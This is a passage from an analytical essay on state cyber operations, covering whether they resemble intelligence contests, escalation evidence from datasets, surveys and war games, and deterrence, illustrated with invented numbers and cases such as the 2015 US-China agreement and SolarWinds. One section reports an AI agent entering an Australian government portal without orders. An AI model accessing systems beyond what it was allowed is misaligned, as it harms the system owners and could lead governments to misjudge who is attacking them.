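2. They race to use it to improve their position.
3. They secretly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances.
4. They sabotage each other's capabilities.
5. They put assets in place to collect intelligence in a future conflict.

A military contest, by contrast, tests physical strength. Armies often show their weapons to make the other side back down, and a war has to end eventually. Intelligence services hide what they can do, and their contest has no natural end.

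The argument is roughly that states mostly use cyber operations to steal, protect or corrupt information, relying on secrecy and deception. Intelligence services did the same before computers, so the internet has changed the methods and scale but not the logic. If so, theories about force and coercion are a poor guide to most cyber operations. No threat will stop a rival service from collecting secrets. A government should instead judge itself by whether it knows more than its rivals without creating new dangers, though this is hard to measure even with access to every secret file.

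Warner's main objection is about scale. Secrecy used to keep intelligence work small, because every extra person who knew about an operation might expose it. During the 2016 American election, a Russian organisation used false social media accounts to reach millions of people, many of whom spread its messages unwittingly. Warner thinks operations of this size differ in kind from Cold War covert action. He also points to things states do openly, such as China censoring foreign websites and Cyber Command publishing malware it has captured from other states.

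Lindsay replies that scale makes intelligence more important but doesn't change what it is; a deception that reaches a million people, for example, is still a deception. He also suspects that Cyber Command prefers military language because it wants independence from the NSA, from which it grew. He may be partly right, but this does little to resolve the disagreement, since Rovner had worked at Cyber Command himself and came to the opposite view.

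Richard Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller argue that campaigns of small operations can shift power. They cite China's attempts to take intellectual property from hundreds or even thousands of companies, though Rovner can answer that stealing a design is easier than building from it and that China's results have been mixed. North Korea is their better example. A UN panel estimated in 2019 that the country had raised about $2 billion for its weapons programmes, partly by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. None of Rovner's five elements describes these thefts very well. The hackers relied on deception, as spies do, but they were after money rather than information, and the money helped North Korea withstand sanctions.

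Nina Kollars, of the Naval War College, objects that the debate gives states too much attention. Three American students, for example, wrote malicious code to disrupt rival hosts of the video game Minecraft, and other people later used it to knock out internet services across the eastern United States. Her objection is a fair one to a general theory of cyber conflict. For a government trying to interpret an intrusion, it mainly adds another possible mistake, which is to take independent hackers for a state, as officials did in Solar Sunrise.

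Volt Typhoon poses a different problem, because whether it fits Rovner's list depends on the version. His 2019 list included sabotage of an adversary's "capabilities", which could cover a power grid. In his contribution to Chesney and colleagues, he narrowed this to *intelligence* capabilities, which excludes a water plant in Guam. His fifth element does not fit either, because it concerns access for collecting information in a war, and American agencies think Volt Typhoon wants access for causing disruption. The broad version can include Volt Typhoon, but it then puts preparing to cut off a city's water in the same category as reading a diplomat's email.

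Rovner does treat the two differently on deterrence, which he considers "mostly irrelevant" in an intelligence contest. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, because they take a lot of time, money and organisation and would provoke such a fierce response that the victim's threats are easy to believe. This is plausible for an attack that blacks out a city. But an intruder who has only collected passwords has not yet done anything that would provoke such a response, so the threat may deter him from using his access but not from getting it.

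## Whether cyber operations lead to wider conflict

Most governments in the cases described so far responded with sanctions, criminal charges or public blame. Ukraine fought Russia, but over territory rather than power cuts. Marks (2019) reported in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* that Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who studies military technology, saw an "emerging consensus" that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory" and may even be the opposite.

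*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) defines escalation as crossing a threshold that at least one side considers critical. A victim can escalate within cyberspace, by responding with a more damaging cyber operation, or outside it, for example by firing missiles. Because only one side has to consider the threshold critical, the other can cross it without knowing.

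### Why retaliation tends to be limited

Borghard and Lonergan's first reason is that the victim may not have a suitable response ready. A government whose banks are knocked offline can quickly do the same to the attacker only if its hackers already have a way in. Planners at US Cyber Command estimated that finding and fixing on a target made up the first 90 percent of any operation. Unlike a bomb, which will damage almost any hangar, code may work only on one version of one program. Tools also go out of date, and General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that they rarely lasted six months. While the victim prepares a response, tempers can cool and diplomats can talk.

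State hackers can gain access to networks before a crisis, as Volt Typhoon did. Borghard and Lonergan argue that defenders may discover such access before it is needed, and that an attacker would struggle to keep it through several rounds of retaliation. The first point is less persuasive than the second, because Volt Typhoon kept its access for years with stolen passwords, which can keep working after a software flaw is fixed. A well-prepared state may therefore have one damaging response ready, but perhaps not a second.

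The next reason is that cyber operations do limited harm. Borghard and Lonergan compare a major attack on a power grid with Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million Americans without electricity in 2012, some of them for weeks. The storm killed 159 people in the United States, about 50 of whom died from cold, falls in the dark or generator fumes during the long power cuts. Even a limited military operation can kill more people than that. But governments also care who caused the deaths. The mine that damaged the *Samuel B. Roberts* in 1988 killed nobody, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Fifty deaths caused by a foreign government's code might provoke at least as strong a response.

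Retaliation, like sabotage, can also end the spying that relied on the same access. The victim needs time to attribute the attack before responding, and may not want to show its evidence to its allies or its own public. A cautious leader therefore has reasons to wait, but one who expects war might use his cyber tools before they stop working. Borghard and Lonergan accept that this incentive may exist when the stakes are high.

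Finally, they doubt that a government would respond with conventional weapons, since no cyber operation has yet caused the kind of violence that makes a public demand it. They identify one dangerous exception. Cyber operations are slow to prepare, which usually calms a dispute but could make it worse when the stakes are high and a state wants to escalate. If the state has no cyber operation ready, it may turn to bombs or missiles because it has nothing milder that would hurt enough.

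### What the incident data show

Valeriano and Maness (2014) collected 110 cyber incidents between rival states for *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*. Only 20 of 126 active rivalries had involved any cyber conflict. In later work with Benjamin Jensen, covering 2000 to 2014, they found that rivals tended to respond only to minor incidents, and usually with about the same severity.

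Version 2.0 of the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID) covers 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. A later journal article, *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), gives 429. Espionage makes up 61 percent of the 433 incidents and simple disruption 28 percent, while 10.7 percent, or about 46 incidents, did more serious damage to the target's systems. The researchers rate severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass death. A few incidents reach 5 or 6, and none is higher.

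No state is known to have used military force in response to any of these incidents. To see how much that proves, suppose each of the 46 more damaging ones had the same independent chance $r$ of provoking a military response. The chance of seeing no such response in all 46 would be

$$(1-r)^{46},$$

which is still about 5 percent when $r$ is one in 16. The data therefore suggest that military retaliation for this kind of operation is uncommon, but they cannot rule out a rate as high as that. Real incidents are not independent, so even this is only a rough guide. For operations above level 6 there are no cases at all, and so no estimate.

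EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers far more incidents, with 3,416 that began between 2000 and 2024. A larger dataset can give a better estimate of how often ordinary operations lead to wider conflict, but it cannot show how a government would respond to a kind of attack that has never happened.

The data may also leave out secret operations. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (2018), Valeriano and Maness acknowledge that researchers can rarely observe failed or ongoing intrusions. They argue that this matters less than it seems, since an attack that nobody notices cannot cause a crisis. This is convincing for failed attacks but not for secret retaliation. In 2018, for example, President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to carry out cyberattacks on Iranian infrastructure. If Iran retaliated for such an attack, outsiders might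 see only the Iranian operation and count it as unprovoked. The dataset would then miss the sequence of attack and retaliation that it was built to detect.

Most publicly known cases since 2020 have not led to wider conflict. After Iranian hackers attacked Albania's systems, the Albanian government considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

### What people say they would do

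Sarah Kreps and Schneider presented Americans with hypothetical cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks that had similar effects, such as the destruction of a power plant. People were much less willing to escalate after the cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider call this difference a firebreak, after the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading.

*Responding to Uncertainty*, another study of public attitudes, points out that the reason for the difference is unclear, since people react to cyber and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways. Without knowing the reason, it is hard to say whether the difference would persist after a real attack that killed people and was widely covered in the press.

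Americans generally favour retaliating in kind against a cyberattack, but survey evidence shows they become more willing to escalate as economic damage and casualties rise. They also want harsher retaliation against a foreign government than against individual hackers. These findings are compatible with a firebreak between cyber and conventional attacks, because a lethal cyberattack can anger people less than an equally lethal bomb and still anger them far more than the theft of a database.

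Leaders choose the response, not voters. Public opinion may encourage a government to fight or restrain it, but leaders have intelligence that the public lacks and will have to face the consequences of their decision. Sukin and Hedgecock questioned American military cadets, who are closer to the profession though still far from the decision. Hiding responsibility, by using cyber operations or proxy groups, made the cadets more likely to escalate but the escalation less intense. An attacker who relies on deniability may therefore face small reprisals more often, which reduces the danger only if those reprisals do not grow.

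In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Brandon Valeriano tested whether having a cyber option changes how people respond to a crisis. They surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents read about two invented nuclear powers with a territorial dispute and several recent crises behind them. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident had set off the new crisis and whether respondents could use cyber operations in reply. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that even people from countries with more escalatory attitudes tended to avoid a military response when they could use a cyber operation instead. In The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, they had drawn a similar conclusion from war games and surveys.

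Using invented countries kept people's feelings about real enemies out of the answers, but it also made the experiment less realistic. The respondents also proposed only an opening strategy, while escalation depends on how the other side reacts. Purple's government might not see a cyberattack on its ports as the mild option.

### Six war games

Schneider reports in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* that in five of the six games studied, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had already caused destruction. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack. The US Naval War College ran the games between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. Players faced an international crisis in which the other side could react, and they could use any instrument of national power. The adversary,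 the players and the intensity of the crisis changed from game to game.

The American teams were just as restrained when they were the victims. The simulated adversaries carried out large cyberattacks, with damage of up to "nuclear effects in allied countries", and the organisers told the teams who was responsible. No team chose to retaliate for the cyberattacks. One player explained, "This is cyber—it's different psychologically."

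These players were much closer to real decision-makers than survey respondents are. But they were all American, and Schneider suggests that a country with such powerful armed forces can ignore cyberattacks that would frighten a weaker one. Conventional fighting also broke out in most of the games, so although cyberattacks did not seem to cause it, the games are not evidence that the crises stayed under control.

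The results are also less reassuring because many players held back on the grounds that cyberattacks could "lead to nuclear war". If officials conclude from this research that cyber operations are safe, they lose that reason for restraint.

In the sixth game, the leader of the American team, who was unusually willing to take risks, opened with cyberattacks on military and domestic targets, then launched a large conventional offensive. General Caine's account of the 2026 attack on Iran, in which Cyber Command was among the first to act, sounds more like this game than the other five. One real war is not enough to overturn the pattern, but it supports Schneider's view that much depends on who is in charge.

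### How a crisis could change the pattern

Healey and Robert Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on misperception, accept most of this evidence. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), they argue that the evidence comes from a fairly peaceful period and may not apply to a less peaceful one. They describe four ways cyber operations can affect a conflict.

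| Mechanism | Circumstances | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | Relative peace, or both sides badly want to limit the conflict | Leaders use cyber operations instead of force |
| Spark | States compete in cyberspace over things they cannot afford to lose | A cyber operation causes the crisis |
| Pull out the big guns | Serious crises become frequent for other reasons | States take greater risks in cyberspace |
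| Escalation inversion | War already seems likely | Each side is tempted to strike first |

Their example of pressure release is from June 2019. Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump ordered air strikes but cancelled them at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people. He approved a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. The episode supports the idea that a cyber operation can replace an air strike, though Trump might have cancelled the strikes even without that option. The operation did not settle the quarrel, and the two countries were at war by 2026.

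The argument that cyber operations could spark wider conflict rests on a long-term trend. Healey and Jervis note that the US military's central cyber force grew from no staff in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while operations became bolder. For example, foreign hackers stole information from both American presidential campaigns in 2008 but did not publish it, whereas Russian hackers published what they stole in 2016.

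Healey and Jervis argue that attacks did not grow only because there were more computers to attack. Hacking email was not new by 2016, they say, but the willingness to publish it was. This is a good answer, but it shows only that states became bolder within cyberspace, not that they came closer to using force. Martin Libicki, whose definition of escalation they mostly follow, would also require each incident to be a response to an earlier one. Healey and Jervis drop that condition because they think a consistent trend over many years can be enough to show escalation. That is reasonable, but without the condition any upward trend can count as escalation. In the rival-state data, no incident went above level 6 even as the cyber forces expanded.

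The escalation inversion is more worrying because it doesn't depend on a new trend. Suppose two states expect to be at war within days, and each has hidden access to the other's air defences. A state that waits may lose its access when the other side changes its passwords or updates its software. This gives both sides a reason to act quickly, although Borghard and Lonergan expect the perishability of access to slow a conflict. Healey and Jervis compare the situation to the mobilisation timetables of 1914, which put pressure on governments to move before their enemies did.

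They also see a danger in the firebreak. If Americans would tolerate a destructive cyberattack, an adversary may think it can launch one with little risk of retaliation. The Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment in which Americans preferred cyberattacks to every other kind of strike, including conventional ones, even when the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success were equal. If leaders share these preferences, the attitude that limits retaliation also makes a first attack more likely.

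Recent wars partly support this account. The Viasat attack and the American cyber operations against Iran both came at the start of the fighting, so states evidently want to use such operations early. But in both cases the attacker had already decided to fight, so neither case shows a cyber operation turning a crisis into a war.

A confrontation between the United States and China would be a stronger test, which is why *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, studies one. If cyber capabilities create their own incentives to use force, those incentives should show up in such a crisis, while political caution might suppress them in calmer times. Research on crises involving nuclear weapons is especially speculative. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* criticizes scholars for predicting both restraint and pre-emptive nuclear use from the same uncertainty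 about cyber vulnerabilities.

Newer work has not settled the disagreement. In a March 2025 article in War on the Rocks, Healey and a co-author accepted that cyber operations had not escalated into conventional war, and described which factors calm such conflicts and which inflame them. Since 2018, American strategy has relied on the hope that constantly disrupting hostile hackers would make them back off and lead both sides to observe unspoken limits. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) argues that this strategy may hurt adversaries but is unlikely to bring lasting stability. Volt Typhoon kept its access during several of those years, which is consistent with that argument, although nobody knows what China would have done if the United States had been more passive.

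### An air strike on hackers

In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber headquarters, shortly after Hamas attempted a cyberattack on Israeli targets. CCDCOE's *Israeli attack against Hamas cyber headquarters in Gaza (2019)* reports that the strike partly destroyed the building and that no official information on casualties could be found. An Israeli military spokesperson said that Hamas "no longer has cyber capabilities after our strike". This claim was evidently too optimistic, because Israel announced further strikes on Hamas's cyber unit in May 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *Israel Says Its Fighter Jets Bombed Buildings Used by Hamas Cyber Unit*.

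The Strategist's *HamasCyberHQ.exe has been removed* (2019) pointed out that air power had been used against hackers before Israel's 2019 strike, although many reports called that strike a first. In 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British citizen who led Islamic State's hackers and had published the personal details of American military personnel. That operation took months to plan, whereas Israel responded almost at once in 2019.

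The strike is weak evidence that a cyberattack can start a war. ZDNet's *In a first, Israel responds to Hamas hackers with an air strike* notes that Hamas had already launched more than 430 rockets and that Israeli forces were fighting in Gaza. The hackers were one more target in an existing conflict. Borghard and Lonergan add that Hamas, like Islamic State, had little ability to escalate in return, unlike China or Russia. But the case does show that a government that would not bomb another country over a cyberattack in peacetime may be willing to bomb its hackers during a war.

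### An intruder that no state sent

Each intruder so far has worked for a state, an armed group or himself. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, entered an Australian government portal without orders from any state. Australia is an ally of the United States, so its officials had little reason to suspect an American attack. They might have reached a very different conclusion if the agent had come from a company in a rival country, such as China.

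The technical evidence could have been almost identical. Investigators would have found that someone had entered a government system from computers belonging to a Chinese company. They could not have seen the agent's instructions, which would be on the company's own machines. Their conclusion would have followed a standard rule of probability:

$$\frac{P(\text{ordered}\mid E)}{P(\text{accident}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{ordered})}{P(\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{ordered})}{P(E\mid\text{accident})}$$

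Here $E$ is the evidence of the intrusion. If an accident and a spying mission would leave much the same traces, the last fraction is close to 1, and the investigators still believe roughly what they did before. Officials who thought that a state was behind nine in ten intrusions from China would be about 90 percent sure that a state was behind this one, which might be a reasonable belief but still wrong.

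According to American intelligence agencies, President Putin was convinced that the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records that embarrassed him. Healey and Jervis describe this belief as one of his reasons for interfering in the 2016 American election. The United States later responded by disrupting the main Russian organisation that spread propaganda online. If Putin was mistaken about the leak, his mistake helped cause an exchange of attacks between the two governments.

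An intrusion into an ordinary government portal would probably lead only to a protest, since states usually respond to apparent spying that way. The danger would be much greater if the agent reached a military network during a crisis over Taiwan. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake espionage for an attack on its nuclear forces, or that malware could spread by accident from other military systems to nuclear ones. An AI agent that strayed into a military network could cause either outcome without anyone having decided to spy. This would worsen the cybersecurity dilemma, because the victim would be trying to work out a government's intentions from an intrusion the government never intended.

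Some evidence could help the victim tell whether the intrusion was an accident or was ordered by a state. An agent that had tried many unrelated systems would look less like a spy than one that went straight to the defence ministry. The company could hand over its records of the agent's instructions and actions, although a suspicious victim might think them forged. The use of an AI agent would not in itself show that the intrusion was an accident, because a state's hackers can use one too. A warning from the company or its government before the victim had noticed the intrusion would be more convincing, because a spy's employer would normally keep quiet.

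## How the label changes which threats are believed

A government that has identified an intruder still has to decide what to call the intrusion. Other states will judge from the label what they would risk by trying the same thing. A government that calls the intrusion war threatens a heavier punishment than one that calls it espionage, but it would also lose more by carrying out that punishment, so attackers have more reason to doubt the threat.

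### One operation under three labels

With the attacker's own costs added to the earlier inequality, an attacker holds back when

$$pG < K + qC.$$

The new term, $K$, is what the attacker gives up, whatever happens, by using staff, tools and access on this operation instead of elsewhere. As before, $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ the gain, $q$ the chance of punishment and $C$ the harm that punishment would do to the attacker. All five are the attacker's estimates, so a threat has no effect unless it changes them.

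Suppose a state's hackers could break into a foreign jet-engine maker, copy its designs and then wipe its servers, much as hackers did to Sony. Officials could call this espionage because of the copying or sabotage because of the wiping, and a politician would probably call it war. The numbers below are invented. Success is worth 60 to the attacker and has a one in two chance, so the expected gain, $pG$, is 30. The operation costs 5.

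| Label | Threatened punishment | $C$ | $q$ | $K + qC$ | Does the attacker hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Expelled diplomats, criminal charges | 10 | 0.6 | 11 | No |
| Sabotage | Heavy sanctions, hacking in return | 80 | 0.4 | 37 | Yes |
| Act of war | Air strikes | 1,000 | 0.02 | 25 | No |

The punishment for an act of war is a hundred times worse than the punishment for espionage, but the attacker thinks it is thirty times less likely. The evidence against the attacker is the same in all three rows, so the likelihoods differ only because the victim is more willing to carry out some threats than others.

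To find how much belief each threat needs, solve for the value of $q$ at which the two sides are equal:

$$q^* = \frac{pG - K}{C}.$$

The sabotage threat deters an attacker only if they put the chance of punishment above about 31 percent, and the war threat only if they put it above 2.5 percent. For espionage the threshold is 250 percent, so even certain punishment would not deter them. The war threat fails only narrowly, since an attacker who put the chance of air strikes at 3 percent would hold back. Nuclear threats can work in roughly the same way, even when few people expect anyone to carry them out. But nobody can really tell a 2 percent chance from a 3 percent one, and an attacker may well treat both as zero.

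The table also simplifies by giving each label a single punishment. A government that calls an attack an act of war and then does not fight can still impose sanctions. The graver label therefore weakens deterrence only if the empty threat of war makes the government's lesser threats less believable too.

### Nye's four means

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that nuclear weapons had given people too narrow an idea of deterrence. The United States has tried to prevent nuclear attack completely, but much hostile activity in cyberspace is more like crime, which governments try to deter even though they can't prevent all of it. Nye describes four ways to deter such activity.

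Two of the means of deterrence are familiar: punishment and denial. Nye says denial can also raise $K$ by wasting the attacker's time. He counts quick recovery as a form of denial, and suggests that Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently if it had understood how resilient the United States was.

Entanglement means that a successful attack would also hurt the attacker, because the two economies depend on each other. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell some of China's large dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that the sale would cost China a great deal, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea trades so little that entanglement hardly restrains it.

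Norms work through reputation. A state that breaks a widely shared rule may lose more standing than the attack is worth, provided others can tell who did it. Denial and entanglement work without attribution. Some scholars would not count entanglement and norms as deterrence, but Nye considers that mainly a question of words.

He matches the four means to the kind of attacker and how serious the act is. Applied to war, sabotage and espionage, his argument implies roughly the following.

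| | Punishment | Denial | Entanglement | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Military threats are believable | Quick recovery lowers the gain | Strong between major economies | Laws of armed conflict |
| Sabotage | Sanctions are more believable than force | Backups and spare equipment help | Depends on how far the damage spreads | A proposed peacetime ban on damaging critical infrastructure |
| Espionage | Weak, since the victim spies too | The main defence, but skilled services often get in | Weak, since the victim's economy keeps running | Weak, except against commercial theft |

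Espionage by a major power is therefore the hardest case to deter, because none of the four means works well against it. A ban on spying tools would not help much either, because the same program can be used for legitimate or hostile purposes. That is why Nye prefers rules that protect certain targets to rules that forbid certain code.

### Attacks that have not happened

Since the 1990s people have warned that hackers could black out much of the United States, but no state has done it. Nye concludes that it is hard to know whether deterrence is the reason. To show that a threat prevented an attack, a historian would have to work out what the other government would have done without the threat.

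Attackers may also hold back because they cannot be sure what their code will do in a complicated network, or whether it will spread to their own. According to former officials, uncertainty about damage and respect for the laws of war may have kept the United States from using cyber weapons against Iraqi air defences in 2003 and Libyan ones in 2011, without either country having to threaten anything.

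Nye quotes Lindsay's claim that deterrence "works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". The pattern is real, but we would expect it from Gartzke's account of what attackers gain, even if nobody made threats.

The effect of a warning can be hard to judge even when it concerns one particular act. In September 2016 President Obama reportedly warned President Putin against interfering in the American election, and a second warning went over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration claimed a success. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals, in which case they had little to give up by stopping.

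### Charges, sanctions and the 2015 agreement

American efforts to stop Chinese commercial espionage are a better test, because the American threat concerned spying that was already happening. In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398, the first criminal charges against known state hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and six victims. Prosecutors alleged that one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China. Another allegedly took SolarWorld's cost figures and its lawyers' confidential messages about a trade dispute.

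The officials who announced the charges used different names for the offence. The head of the FBI called it espionage, one prosecutor called it theft, another called it burglary, and Attorney General Eric Holder accused China of trying to "illegally sabotage American companies". By the usual definition it was espionage, since the victims' systems mostly kept working. But prosecutors charged it as an ordinary crime, which made prison and financial penalties natural responses.

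China reacted by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to freeze the property of foreign hackers, and late that summer newspapers reported that he was about to use it against Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", as the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington the following week. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* (2018), sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, so Beijing sent a senior party official to negotiate.

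On 25 September the two presidents announced an agreement. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" online theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". A government could therefore excuse a theft by saying that it had not known about it, or that it wanted the design for its air force. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that both leaders tacitly accepted that hacking for national security would continue.

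Obama kept open the threat of sanctions on individuals and companies. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said he could still impose them and would watch whether actions followed words. According to Obama, Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

The agreement did not cover the theft of the OPM personnel records, which came to light the same year. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that he "kind of salutes" the hackers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*. The United States could therefore make a believable threat over thefts it called commercial, but there was little it could threaten over the OPM theft.

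### Whether the theft stopped

*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company believed were Chinese or working for China. Segal and Laskai read its figures as showing a fall in compromised networks from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The criminal charges might have, since they came at about the right time, as did Xi's reorganisation of the army's hackers and his campaign against officers who used state resources for private gain. FireEye also credits public exposure of Chinese hacking, which is plausible, but its own researchers had exposed Unit 61398 in 2013 and had some interest in thinking that exposure mattered. Kevin Mandia of FireEye told Fortune (2016) that all the causes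 had contributed.

Some of the decline may not have been real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warns that Chinese hackers may have become stealthier or turned to other countries. It cites a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. If the hackers only changed targets, the United States deterred theft from American companies without reducing theft overall.

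By November 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking the agreement. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, spoke of a resurgence over the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. He also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 (Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking deal* (2018)). Both could be true if theft fell sharply and then partly rebounded.

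Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit for moving the work from noisy army hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, as it had already planned. Or it may have kept its promise until the United States imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment, after which it had little to gain from doing so.

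If the second explanation is right, $C$ in the inequality should be corrected to count only the harm that comes *because* of the attack. A punishment deters only if the attacker can avoid it by holding back. Once China expected to suffer economically whether or not it stole, the threat of more economic pain deterred it less.

American prosecutors meanwhile kept bringing charges. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) counts 23 further sets, against people from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams 2018) gives its verdict on the effort against China in its title. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* says the defendants will almost certainly never appear in an American court and that the strategy looks like "a spectacular failure" as deterrence. *Evolutions in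 the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Bund 2020) points out that charges can serve other aims and audiences. For example, they may persuade allies or warn companies even if they don't deter any hackers.

China made its one clear concession when it expected sanctions within days and had a summit to protect. This fits the sabotage row of the invented table, in which a moderate punishment that the attacker finds likely deters better than either extreme. The timing also suggests that the summit made the threat more effective than usual, and a president cannot arrange a state visit every time he wants to deter theft.

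### The response to SolarWinds

The United States answered the SolarWinds hack in April 2021 by expelling ten Russian diplomats, imposing sanctions on Russian technology companies and restricting American banks' dealings in Russian government debt. President Biden said he could have gone further but had chosen to be proportionate. Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return.

The punishment did not stop the spying. That October, Microsoft reported that the same Russian group was attacking companies that resell cloud services, and in January 2024 it reported that the group had read the email of some senior Microsoft executives. Perhaps Russia would have done more without the sanctions, but there is no sign that it thought them worth avoiding. The sanctions also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election, so Russian officials could not have known how much of the punishment they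 would have avoided by not hacking SolarWinds.

This is close to the prediction in the espionage row. The United States identified the culprit and punished it, so $q$ was high, but the spying was still worth the penalty. A larger penalty might have changed that, but would have been harder to justify for ordinary spying.

### Contest in place of deterrence

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think it is a basic mistake to rely on deterrence in cases like this, because deterrence fails below the level of armed attack and better threats will not fix it. Fischerkeller and Harknett made the case in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), and the three expanded it into a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Goldman is a strategist at US Cyber Command, which adopted a version of the idea.

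Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deterrence succeeds when the other side stays away.
2. Networks connect rivals all the time, and software always has flaws to exploit, so rivals never really stay away.
3. A state can take what it wants before the victim reacts, and can keep each operation too small to justify force.
4. A victim that waits to punish each loss will suffer many small ones, which add up.
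5. It should therefore act continuously, by fixing its own flaws and disrupting hostile hackers before they strike.

*Cyber Persistence and National Security* (Fischerkeller 2023) argues that nuclear security depends on what the adversary believes, whereas security in cyberspace depends on keeping the initiative. In terms of the inequality, a defender who took this view would mostly give up on $q$ and $C$ and work on $p$ and $K$. The label would then hardly matter below armed attack, because the defender would be relying on its own operations instead of the attacker's fear.

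Nye answers in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that disrupting attackers also reinforces deterrence, because it raises their costs. This seems right, since an attacker that has to rebuild its servers every month has a higher $K$. That is denial, even if the defender does some of the work on other people's machines. The two sides are partly arguing about a definition, and *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* (2022) begins its discussion of the dispute there. It also distinguishes general from specific deterrence. No threat will stop China from hacking American networks in general, but a threat might still stop it from shutting down a particular pipeline.

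The 2015 agreement fits the theory poorly, because China made a concession when it expected sanctions, even though commercial theft was far below the threshold of armed attack. Fischerkeller and his colleagues could fairly reply that the decline in theft began earlier and the theft later resumed, so the threat produced only a pause. But a pause of two or three years would still help a company with a design to protect.

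There is also little evidence that constant contest works better. The reviewer for War on the Rocks praised the book's account of how states compete online but thought its policy advice was weaker. Volt Typhoon persisted through several years of constant contest, and breaking into hackers' networks to disrupt them can add to the mutual fear that Buchanan described.

The disagreement has narrowed. Fischerkeller's *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* gives deterrence a place beside defence and constant contest. Both camps accept that threats can prevent an armed attack but don't expect them to end spying. They still disagree about the acts in between, including most sabotage, where a threat was most useful in the example with invented numbers.

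### What a wrong label costs

If a president calls espionage an act of war and then only expels some diplomats, other governments will be less likely to believe his later threats. Suppose this lowers the attacker's estimate of $q$ for the sabotage threat from 0.4 to 0.3. The attacker's expected loss falls from 37 to 29, just below the 30 it hopes to gain, so the threat of sanctions no longer deters it and it goes ahead. Senator Durbin risked less when he talked of war over SolarWinds, because a senator doesn't command the armed forces.

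A leader who tells the public that the country is under attack may intend to carry out his threat to retaliate. He may then find it hard to settle for a protest, even after investigators conclude that the intruders only copied files. His rivals can also call his own country's spying an attack.

The opposite mistake, treating sabotage as espionage, is easier to make because it lets a government avoid acting. Officials who find wiped servers can say that a spy was covering his tracks, and they may believe it. But the next saboteur will then expect the punishment for espionage, and so expect to lose 11 in total and gain 30. Even if that punishment were certain, it would be too small to deter him. The mislabelling therefore makes sabotage more attractive, though the victim probably won't see the result for months or years.

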